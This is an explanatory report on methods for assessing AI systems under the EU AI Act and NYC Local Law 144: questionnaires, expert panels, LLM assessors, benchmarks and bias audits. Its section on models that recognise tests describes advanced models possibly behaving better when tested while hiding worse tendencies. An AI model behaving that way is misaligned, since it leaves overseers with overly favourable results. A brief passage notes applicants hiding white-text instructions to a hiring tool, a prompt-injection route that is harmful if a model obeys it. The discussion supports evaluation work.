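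The project manager at the ranking tool's supplier would define performance criteria during design and attach the specification. Later items require the company to confirm that the model meets those criteria after training, in testing and in real use. The data scientist would also report how the model performs on extreme values and on protected attributes such as sex. This is better than ALTAI because the company has to commit to criteria before it sees the results. But the company still chooses the criteria, a "short description" is enough evidence for the item on protected attributes, and all four respondents are on the side of the organisation under assessment.

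The completed protocol stays confidential unless a contract or a legal dispute requires its disclosure. The company also produces a summary for the EU's database of high-risk systems. It can choose to publish a scorecard on the system's purpose, values, data and governance as well. In the sample scorecard, an invented retailer lists fairness among its values and discloses that it uses customers' gender and age. The scorecard's four text boxes don't include how often the system is wrong or which people its errors affect, although Floridi and colleagues suggest adding a risk score.

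The assessment catalogue that the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS published in 2021 covers six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor first rates the possible harm in each area as low, medium or high. A low rating needs only a justification. For areas rated medium or high, the developer sets goals, with numbers where possible, documents what it did to reach them and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The assessor then looks at conflicts between the areas. Requiring only a justification for low ratings saves a lot of pointless paperwork, but it gives companies a strong incentive to rate the harm as low.

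Even an honest company may lack the information to answer a questionnaire. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers guiding questions for hiring systems built on another company's language model. To answer them, the hiring system's provider needs information from the model's maker, and the AI Act guarantees only part of it. A supplier that rebuilt the ranking tool on another company's model might never learn what was in the training data.

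Free online checkers reduce the work much further. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 of them, eight of which were questionnaires. They found no checker that tested whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. Ten covered the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, but only four or five covered each of the main duties that follow, such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. Tao and colleagues point out that these duties require evidence about datasets and working practices, which a few questions can't supply. Some of the checkers are offered only as a way to classify a system, which is a problem only if the user does no further assessment.

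Questionnaires are worth using. They cost little, and a team can complete one before there is anything to test, when a bad idea is still easy to drop. They also cover matters that testing a model can't, such as who has the authority to switch it off. Their main weakness is that a careless team can give the same answers as a careful one.

### Z-Inspection, an expert panel

An expert panel can question the answers given in a questionnaire. In Z-Inspection, a group of outside experts studies one system together with its owners, the people responsible for developing or using it. In *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*, Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023) describe the process and what they learned from five assessments. Many of them developed Z-Inspection, so this is an insiders' account.

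The process has three phases. In the set-up phase, the panel establishes who asked for the assessment, what will happen to the results, who has a conflict of interest and which parts of the system to cover. The researchers found that 10 to 20 experts worked best. Their sample team has 15 members: a leader, a note-taker, two of the system's owners, three experts in its field, three technical experts, two lawyers, two ethicists and one representative of its users. Their list of roles also includes representatives of the people whom the system affects, but the sample team has none, so a similar panel for the ranking tool would include a recruiter but no applicant.

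In the assess phase, the owners present the system in workshops, and the panel develops scenarios of how people will use it and what could go wrong. For the ranking tool, one scenario might follow a recruiter with 300 applications left on a Friday afternoon, and another an applicant returning to work after five years of caring for a parent. The owners have to turn vague statements such as "the tool is fair" into precise claims and support them with evidence. Vetter and colleagues noticed that owners tended to control the account of how their system would affect people, even when they had little experience of its wider effects.

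The experts then split into groups by background, such as lawyers or doctors, and each group writes its own report before reading the others. This keeps one confident group from deciding what the others focus on. Next, the panel maps each problem to the expert group's seven requirements, which helps a programmer explain why a technical fault is also an ethical one.

In the resolve phase, the panel makes recommendations based on the kind of conflict it has found. If two values can't both be satisfied, the owners should say openly which one they favoured and why. If better data or engineering could ease the conflict, the panel recommends that work. Sometimes the panel finds and recommends an option that satisfies both values.

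Four of the five systems were medical. One estimated the risk of heart disease, another recognised cardiac arrest in emergency calls, a third helped dermatologists understand a model's assessments of skin lesions, and the fourth scored lung damage in Covid-19 patients. The fifth system monitored heather fields from satellite images. The panels found, among other problems, that some systems performed differently for different groups of patients and that some patients had not given informed consent to the use of AI. In the Covid-19 system, severity scores were difficult to link to the images they were based on. The panel mapped this problem to the requirements for human oversight, technical robustness and transparency.

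The skin lesion case shows the value of dissent. Two defensible expert opinions conflicted, and the open argument led the owners to reconsider their tool's main goal. A questionnaire with one answer box per question would probably have hidden the disagreement.

However, panels take a lot of time, and the members of these ones were unpaid volunteers. They could not review the systems' code or security, or deliberately attack the systems, because too few qualified people were available. The process also depends on owners volunteering their systems, handing over the relevant information and acting on the advice. Vetter and colleagues compare its role to that of scientific peer review, with non-binding recommendations, and describe how to get owners to follow them as an open question. The supermarket chain can learn a great deal about the ranking tool from a panel's report, but the report doesn't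 give the tool a pass or a fail.

The largest panel, on the Covid-19 system, had more than 40 experts, who listed over 50 problems. The organisers first tried to merge duplicates by sorting the problems by requirement. This worked badly because different groups had put similar problems under very different requirements. They then wrote software that grouped descriptions with similar meanings, and people from each group agreed on a final list.

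### Would a second assessor reach the same answer?

If an assessment's result depends on who carries it out, a supplier can keep trying assessors until it gets a result it likes. One way to check for this dependence is to have two people assess the same system separately and count how often they agree, but this count can be badly misleading.

Suppose two assessors answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about the ranking tool, where "no" indicates a problem. Each answers "no" five times, but never to the same question as the other. Their answers match on 90 questions, even though they agree on none of the problems.

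Krippendorff's alpha is a statistic that corrects for this:

*α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ*

Dₒ is the disagreement between the assessors, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same answers were assigned at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, Dₒ is 0.10. Since 5% of all answers are "no", Dₑ is about 0.095. Alpha is therefore about −0.05, which means the two assessors agreed slightly less than expected by chance.

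Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with real experts in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*. They used a language model to write requirements for two systems, a hiring tool that ranks résumés and a program that analyses medical scans. Five AI ethics experts then rated 37 of the requirements from 1 to 5. On correctness, both ratings fell on the same side of the pass mark in 91% of pairs, but alpha was −0.13. Almost every rating was a 4 or a 5, so the experts thought well of the requirements, but we can't tell from the ratings whether they would agree on which ones were weak.

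The experts also judged how the AI Act would classify each system. All five considered the hiring tool high-risk. For the medical program, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one couldn't tell. They probably disagreed more about the medical program because the Act explicitly names hiring, whereas the medical program's classification depended on a debatable reading of the rules on biometric data.

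Evidence from a different task supports this. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 requirements from the Act by type. They agreed most on duties to produce documents and least on requirements where they needed expertise to recognise a risk specific to AI. Two assessors of the ranking tool would probably agree on whether a log exists, but they seem much less likely to agree on whether human oversight is adequate.

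None of this directly measures the repeatability of ALTAI or Z-Inspection. Borg and colleagues produced one joint assessment, and Vetter and colleagues don't report giving the same system to two separate panels. Repeatability would be fairly easy to check for both methods. A supplier could start by having two employees who did not build the tool answer the questionnaire separately, using the same evidence, and record where their answers differ before discussing them.

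### Language models as assessors

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that an assessment under the AI Act can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system. A language model could read the same documentation in minutes, so they tested whether its verdicts would match those of people with legal training.

Real compliance documents are mostly confidential, so the researchers had a model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation. The excerpts cover eight kinds of high-risk system and five articles of the Act, with three excerpts for each combination. They steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards some violation. Three raters, from a group of six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers, scored each excerpt from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant).

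Alpha among the raters was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate. They suggest this may be partly because the Act is so new that the raters had no court rulings or finished technical standards to guide them.

Ten models then scored the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each model with the median human score. They used weighted kappa, which also corrects for chance and penalises large differences more than small ones. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.863 and came within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The weakest, OpenAI's o3 mini, reached 0.624. It was too lenient, scoring 54% of the excerpts higher than the human median and fewer than 2% lower. When the researchers told another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but matched the humans less well on the other measures.

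The figures 0.863 and 0.651 are different statistics, so comparing them doesn't show that the best model is more reliable than a lawyer. A median smooths out one person's odd scores, so a model can match it more closely than the raters match each other. The models are also from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. The more serious limitation is that one model wrote the violations into the excerpts on request. These may be easier to spot than real violations, which a company would be more likely to leave out of its documentation.

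In a follow-up study, *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) put 110 questions about the AI Act to eight assistants in a contest run by the consulting company regenold. The best assistants met about 95% of the criteria for a correct answer and answered about 90% of the questions completely. Only two of the five specialised assistants beat all three off-the-shelf ones overall. Many assistants were wrong about when a provider may use sensitive personal data to look for bias, a question that directly concerns the ranking tool. In 36 of 48 judgements, the answer failed to mention compliance with data protection law. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) provides an open dataset for similar tests, including the classification of systems by risk, though knowing the law is only part of assessing a system.

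Chatbots can also give inconsistent verdicts. Tao and colleagues gave one chatbot the same scenario with two different underlying models. It classified the system as prohibited with GPT-4o and, correctly, as high-risk with GPT-5. In another conversation, the chatbot changed its verdict after the user objected. That change was from a wrong answer to a better one, but a supplier could push the chatbot the other way.

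Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues also had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, rate their 37 requirements. It matched the experts' majority on correctness for every requirement, but a program that gave everything a 5 would have done the same. On clarity, it passed both requirements that the experts had marked down. Tests of a model as an assessor should therefore include plenty of systems that ought to fail.

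For now, a model is probably most useful for checking the file for gaps and contradictions before people assess it. For example, it could flag that the supplier of the ranking tool promises human oversight on one page and describes automatic rejection on another. But if both pages describe the same careful oversight and the recruiters have never practised it, a model that reads only the documentation cannot detect the problem.

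## Running technical tests

Testers run a system on chosen inputs and score the outputs to find out what it actually does, which may differ from what is documented. The supplier of the ranking tool has to make most of its own tests because nobody else has its applications or its cut-off. Testing is easier for developers of language models because they can use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Anyone can run a benchmark on any model and compare the scores.

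Researchers built most benchmarks to measure ability, with no law or guideline in mind. COMPL-AI, a project of ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, tries to connect these benchmarks to the EU AI Act. The project makes it easy to see what is lost when a principle is turned into a score.

### From six principles to benchmarks

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, started from six of the seven principles in the Act's Recital 27, leaving out accountability because the Act doesn't define it. They gathered the Act's duties under each principle, rewrote them as 18 technical requirements for a language model, and looked for published benchmarks that could measure each requirement.

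The method works best on disclosure, where anyone can follow each step and object to it. Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The method translates this into a requirement that a language model not pass itself off as human. The test has 74 yes-or-no questions, some straightforward and some misleading, to which the model should reply that it isn't human. The score is the share it gets right. Claude 3 Opus scored 1.00, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.59 and Yi-34B 0.36.

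| Principle | Technical requirements | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, resistance to cyberattack, corrigibility | Can an attacker trick the model into revealing a password? |
| Privacy and data governance | Suitable training data, no copyright infringement, user privacy | Does the model complete a person's name with the right email address? |
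| Transparency | Capabilities and limitations, interpretability, disclosure, traceability, explainability, three kinds of documentation | Does the model deny being human? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Absence of bias, absence of discrimination | Does the model's guess at a person's income depend on their sex? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Environmental impact, no harmful content | Does the model continue an ambiguous text in a toxic way? |

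Twelve of the 18 requirements have a benchmark. Three others require the provider to write documents, and environmental impact is assessed with a form about the energy used in training. The researchers found no usable measure for the remaining two, explainability and corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse what the system does).

The first row is empty because human oversight depends on the system and the people around it, and COMPL-AI tests only the model. This is a reasonable limit for a benchmark suite, but a hiring system built on a model with perfect scores could still have recruiters who never overrule it.

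### What the 2024 scores meant

GPT-4 Turbo scored highest overall of the 12 models tested, at 0.84 out of 1. Claude 3 Opus followed with 0.82, and Mistral-7B and Llama 2-7B came last with 0.72. Much newer models have replaced all 12, but the scores are still useful for judging the method.

Traceability requires that software can recognise a model's text as machine-made. The test for it needs a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the text, and a way to detect that pattern. Every model scored 0 because no provider offered either.

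The privacy scores are poor evidence of whether a model has memorised personal data. Every model scored 1 because the test could not detect memorised data in any of them. The test gives a model a person's name and checks whether it returns that person's email address, which can only happen if both were in the training data. Guldimann and colleagues couldn't see the training data of most of the models, so they tried names and addresses from a public collection of text. A model that had memorised thousands of other people's addresses would also have scored 1. They acknowledge that this makes the benchmark largely ineffective.

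For interpretability, they used a stand-in, the expected calibration error. It measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence and computes

*ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|*

where *n_b* is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.12. This is good to know before relying on the model, but it doesn't help anyone understand an answer. An applicant who learns that the ranking tool's scores are well calibrated still has no idea why she got a 31.

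The Act requires providers to inform their customers about a model's capabilities and limitations. COMPL-AI represents this duty with tests of general knowledge, reasoning and coding, and better results raise the model's transparency score. A provider that honestly published its model's poor coding results would meet the requirement, but those results would still lower the score.

COMPL-AI takes plain averages at every level because the Act doesn't rank its requirements. Mistral-7B's score of 0.51 for absence of discrimination is the average of 1.00 on guessing people's incomes and 0.02 on giving similar recommendations to different groups, so it describes neither result. On robustness, the same model scored 0.98 on knowledge questions to which testers had added typos, synonyms and other changes that shouldn't matter. It scored 0.12 on film reviews that testers had edited to reverse the opinion,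 where random guessing would score about 0.50.

Even GPT-4 Turbo's first place depends on how the researchers averaged the scores. They couldn't run every benchmark on Claude 3 Opus, and they left the missing ones out of its averages. GPT-4 Turbo got 0.98 for interpretability, for example, while Claude 3 Opus got no score. Averaging only the benchmarks run on both models gives 0.82 for each.

COMPL-AI has no threshold for compliance, and its developers say they can't turn scores into verdicts until official standards exist. They did conclude that none of the models complied with the EU AI Act, but their main reason, which can be checked without a benchmark, was that the providers had published too little about their training data and process.

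### Later versions and results

LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports tests of two small models that DeepSeek made by further training models from Meta and Alibaba. They ranked last for cybersecurity on COMPL-AI's leaderboard and below average for bias, but did well on toxicity. They were better than the original models on toxicity but worse on bias and on resisting attacks, so a company that adapts somebody else's model can't assume that the old test results still apply. This is a press release from a company that sells AI evaluations, and it gives no scores.

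ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have since rebuilt the *COMPL-AI* suite with harder tests. Its documentation mentions 23 benchmarks but lists 27, nine of which measure capabilities. None of the 27 covers privacy, copyright, traceability or human oversight. The developers caution that scores from the two versions are not comparable, even on the same benchmark, because the way it is run may have changed. A provider therefore can't compare old and new scores to show that its models have improved since 2024.

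Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, describe a dashboard for COMPL-AI's requirements at the bank BNP Paribas. It adds thresholds at 0.40 and 0.70, which the researchers call policy choices, not properties of the Act. A gauge combines four requirements into one figure. When the team tried the dashboard on four open models, every model got the same score on two of those requirements. Robustness was always 1.000 because the proper test couldn't run on the bank's set-up and a cruder check replaced it. Privacy was always 0.728 because the test scanned invented bank documents instead of the model. These two scores contributed about 35 of Llama 3.1 8B's 66 points.

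The dashboard flags the cruder check further down the page, and it helps people read results. Ten employees, nine of them AI researchers, answered 45% of factual questions about an evaluation correctly from the raw files and 70% with the dashboard. However, seven of the ten could count the benchmarks that had run when using the raw files, and only three could with the dashboard. With ten people this drop may be chance, but it's concerning because a manager who approves a model needs to know what nobody tested.

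### Testing whole applications in Singapore

A company usually deploys a model inside an application that has its own documents, filters and users. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* points out that a model that does well on a leaderboard may still fail in such an application. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), began its Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to learn how to test the whole application. The pilot paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms.

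The organisations included banks, hospitals, software companies and an airport, and about half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore. Each application had to use a language model or similar technology and be live or in preparation for launch. The tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed the application. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), accuracy and robustness were the most common concern, followed by industry rules and offensive or unsafe content.

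MIND Interview, which screens and evaluates job candidates, closely resembles the ranking tool. Its tester, Fairly, measured bias with impact ratios by sex, by race and by both together. An impact ratio compares groups' selection rates, as the four-fifths rule does. Measuring sex and race together matters because a tool can have acceptable ratios for women and for an ethnic minority while still excluding women from that minority.

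At Changi General Hospital, an application summarised patients' medical reports and recommended follow-up care. A standard quality score that compares the final summary with one a doctor has approved may weight every fact equally, so a summary with the wrong number of polyps could still score well. The tester, Softserve, added two checks inside the application. One checked the facts the model had extracted against a correct list, and the other ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see which recommendation should follow. If the final recommendation is wrong, these checks help show whether the model misread the report or misapplied the guideline.

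Only five of the 17 cases used standard benchmarks, mostly for general risks such as toxic content. A standard benchmark can't contain the right answers to questions about a company's internal documents. Ten cases used simulations of unusual situations, nine used data specific to the application, and seven used red-teaming, in which testers attack the system.

Finding or generating suitable test data was the most common difficulty, affecting 13 of the 17 cases. The hospital, for example, had old records, but someone still had to annotate them. Confidentiality or security limits affected five cases, and problems with the application's speed or access to it affected five. In three cases, the application gave different answers to the same input, which made the results hard to repeat. Teams needed human experts throughout, including to check the language models that many of them used to grade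 answers. The report gives the number of teams using these models as both 13 and 14.

The organisers chose not to see the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, but the pilot therefore documents how people test, not how many applications passed or whether the tests prevented harm. The pilot has continued since July 2025 as the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Its lessons also went into IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines. An early draft of the kit covered false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and attacks, so a company worried about discrimination in hiring would have needed other guidance as well.

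### How many tests are enough

Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred test cases, which supports a weaker claim than people tend to expect.

Suppose the ranking tool sometimes fails to read an application and gives it a score of 0. The supplier tests *n* applications and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set that chance to 5%:

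*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean result would happen less than one time in 20.

| Tests with no failures | Failure rate supported, with 95% confidence | Applications that could still fail each year, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Below about 10% | Up to 1,000 |
| 300 | Below about 1% | Up to 100 |
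| 3,000 | Below about 0.1% | Up to 10 |
| 30,000 | Below about 0.01% | Up to 1 |

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. By the same rule, Claude 3 Opus's perfect score on 74 disclosure questions is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4%. A single failure in 300 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

Testers need about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. In a guest essay in the pilot's report, a co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI mistakenly puts the number at about 10,000, which would give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The correct figure strengthens his main point that testers should look for likely trouble spots instead of relying on brute force.

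The tests need to be independent. If the supplier makes 300 tests by rewording 30 applications ten times each, and the tool fails on particular applications regardless of the wording, the supplier has effectively run only 30 tests. Rerunning the same tests after fixing a fault is also weak evidence that the fix works generally, because the engineers may have fixed only those cases. The supplier needs new applications for the second round.

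The result also applies only to inputs like the ones tested. Passing three thousand tests on typed English applications is very little evidence that the tool can handle scanned ones, and even less that it can withstand attacks. A random sample of last year's applications doesn't represent an applicant who hides instructions to the tool in white text on a white page, and if her trick works, she can post it online for others to use.

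### What benchmarks leave out

Adding more items to a test doesn't make it valid if they measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many claimed to measure something broad, such as reasoning or safety, without a clear or agreed definition of it, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato, Noroozian and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 100 studies critical of benchmarks and found similar weaknesses, along with poor documentation and commercial incentives to chase high scores.

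Leaked questions are another problem, because a model trained on a benchmark's questions can score well from memory. The supplier of the ranking tool can avoid this by testing on applications that arrived after training, but avoiding it is harder for the developer of a language model trained on much of the internet.

Benchmarks also concentrate on questions that are easy to ask. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to state falsehoods and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own. The sample was small and left out specialised tests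 such as SecureBio, which two of the five developers in the paper's survey used. Other tests may cover these capabilities, but a provider that relied only on these six popular benchmarks would have no evidence about some of the dangers that worry regulators most.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) reports a broader objection, that compliance with the AI Act may be impossible to measure because there are no agreed benchmarks for concepts like bias and interpretability. COMPL-AI's results support only a weaker version of this objection. Disclosure was easy to test, but the privacy score meant almost nothing. Both scores are numbers between 0 and 1, so there is a practical risk that someone will average them.

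### Models that recognise a test

Every method so far relies on the system behaving the same way in a test as in ordinary use. That assumption is safe for the ranking tool, a function that turns an application into a score, but less safe for an advanced language model, which may detect signs that a situation is artificial, such as an implausible company name or an overly convenient temptation.

Some advanced models sometimes write during a test that they appear to be in one. Prandi and colleagues raise a related concern that training may teach a model to refuse harmful requests when the test is obvious, while hiding worse tendencies that subtler prompts can bring out. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves worse outside it. But if the model does behave worse, the test results are too favourable, and a larger sample won't correct them, because even three thousand clean runs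 would only support a claim about how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

Testers can make tests more realistic, for instance by replaying real tasks, and can compare the results with logs of actual use. Both methods have limits, because real tasks contain private data and the most serious failures are so rare that ordinary logs may not contain any.

### What a narrow test can distinguish

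Technical tests can still be useful despite these problems. COMPL-AI's disclosure test, for example, measures one well-defined behaviour and distinguishes between models that the overall score can't tell apart.

| Model | Overall COMPL-AI score | Disclosure questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 0.77 | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.77 | 59% |
| Llama 2-70B | 0.75 | 89% |
| Yi-34B | 0.75 | 36% |

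Llama 3-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo have the same overall score, as do Llama 2-70B and Yi-34B, but the models in each pair differ widely on disclosure. This gap doesn't show in the overall score because the score averages five principles, and disclosure is only one of several requirements under one of them, transparency. A company choosing a model for a customer chatbot can act on the disclosure result but not on an overall score of 0.75.

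Mistral-7B's 99% and Llama 3-8B's 96% differ by about two questions out of 74, which could easily be chance. Seventy-four questions also can't cover every way a customer might ask whether the model is human, and a model that always denies being human can still be biased or leak data.

A good result is harder to interpret than a bad one. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than it does elsewhere, so a high score could overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. A model that fails most of the questions is unlikely to have changed its behaviour to do well on the test.

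## Independent audits, standards and certificates

A supplier that runs all its own tests can choose which results to disclose. An audit reduces that control because someone outside the team that built the system assesses it. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), enforced since July 2023, requires audits of hiring tools.

An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for a job or a promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor can't have helped to build or run the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or the vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

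### Calculating an impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

*impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group*

The auditor has to calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together. Suppose the supermarket chain hires in New York and 2,000 of its 10,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority. The numbers are invented, and a real audit would list several ethnic groups separately. "Selected" here means ranked in the top 2,000.

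| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5,000 | 800 | 16% | 0.67 |
| Men | 5,000 | 1,200 | 24% | 1.00 |
| Minority | 2,000 | 340 | 17% | 0.82 |
| Majority | 8,000 | 1,660 | 20.8% | 1.00 |
| Minority women | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | 0.49 |
| Majority women | 4,000 | 680 | 17% | 0.69 |
| Minority men | 1,000 | 220 | 22% | 0.90 |
| Majority men | 4,000 | 980 | 24.5% | 1.00 |

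The four-fifths convention (a ratio of at least 0.80) comes from guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978. The tool passes on ethnicity alone, with a ratio of 0.82. But minority women are half as likely as majority men to have a recruiter open their application, and an audit that stopped after the first four rows would miss this.

Local Law 144 doesn't adopt the convention or any other pass mark. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.49 has complied and may keep using the tool. But anyone who sues the employer under ordinary discrimination law can use the published ratio as evidence. This risk gives employers a good reason to fix the tool, but an equally good reason to avoid an audit.

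The four-fifths convention is a rule of thumb that works badly for small numbers. If ten women and ten men apply for a job and the tool selects three women and four men, the ratio is 0.75, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.00. The convention can also miss important gaps when numbers are large. The minority's ratio of 0.82 is above the 0.80 threshold, but among 10,000 applicants a gap that size would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. An auditor should report both the size of the gap and how likely chance is to explain it.

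The city's rules can also make a tool look fairer than it is. For tools that give scores, the rules use the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the share selected. Suppose 47% of women and 53% of men score above the median. The ratio is then 0.89, and an auditor who treated the ranking tool as a scoring tool could publish that figure alone. But recruiters read only the top fifth of the applications, where the ratio is 0.67.

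Pooling data has a similar effect. The rules let an employer rely on an audit that combines data from several employers, as long as the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Say the supplier's other customers had 20,000 female and 20,000 male applicants, and the tool selected 20% of each. Adding the supermarket's applicants changes the rates to 19.2% for women and 20.8% for men, a ratio of 0.92. The supermarket could post this ratio on its website, even though it doesn't show how the tool treats the supermarket's own female applicants.

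A tool that picked applications at random would also score close to 1.00 for every large group. Since the law covers only sex, race and ethnicity, a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could still get perfect audit scores.

### How many employers posted an audit

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the required documents at 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (just under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

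The other 373 may not have broken the law. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, a tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. The supermarket would struggle to deny that its tool qualifies, because nobody opens the bottom 8,000 applications. A chain whose recruiters skim every application could call the score one factor among several and post nothing. Outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a chain that uses no tool or one that is ignoring the law.

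The posted audits are a poor guide to the hiring tools in use. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the posted audits showed impact ratios above 0.80. Most tools may be that fair, but an employer with a bad result has a strong incentive to drop the tool or decide that the law doesn't cover it, rather than post the audit.

### Checking the city's enforcement

The law's weak point is that it relies on the city to notice missing or bad audits. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department checked 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper.

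The 17 problems are potential violations, and some may involve the same company. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that they concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. Even so, the gap between one and 17 is hard to explain by differences in judgement. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but DLA Piper reports that the department used neither when deciding on potential violations.

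The 32 companies were also the ones that had posted something. The department relied mostly on complaints to find the rest, and in two years it received two about hiring tools, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, three-quarters never reached the department, and Timko and Schmidt mention a caller whom the hotline told to complain to the employer. Applicants also can't complain about being ranked by software unless they know it happened, which is difficult if the employer hasn't posted a notice.

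The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints, more technical help and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these audits, so they have an interest in stronger enforcement, but the refusals are probably the most important part of the reply, because handling complaints better will not uncover many violations when there have been only two complaints.

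It is still unclear how much has changed in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division, which has made algorithmic decisions one of its targets. But the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) plans no new rules on hiring tools, though it plans them on other subjects, including horse-drawn cabs and funeral prices. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside the department to take complaints and recommend action, and the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still warned employers about what could happen if the department carried out the recommendations.

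Other states have not copied the audit requirement. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows parts of New York's framework but requires notices instead of audits, although courts may consider evidence that an employer tested for bias. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned uses of AI in employment that have a discriminatory effect, as well as the use of zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group. The Illinois approach focuses on results, which are what applicants care about, but applicants who suspect discrimination have no published figures to start from.

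### An audit that companies responded to

The best-known evidence that an audit can lead to repairs comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess from a photograph whether someone is a woman or a man. The audit used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products made few mistakes on lighter-skinned men and many on darker-skinned women.

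Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same photographs through the three companies' products again in August 2018, after all three had released new versions. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error rate on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same group, August 2018 | Everyone, August 2018 |
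|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
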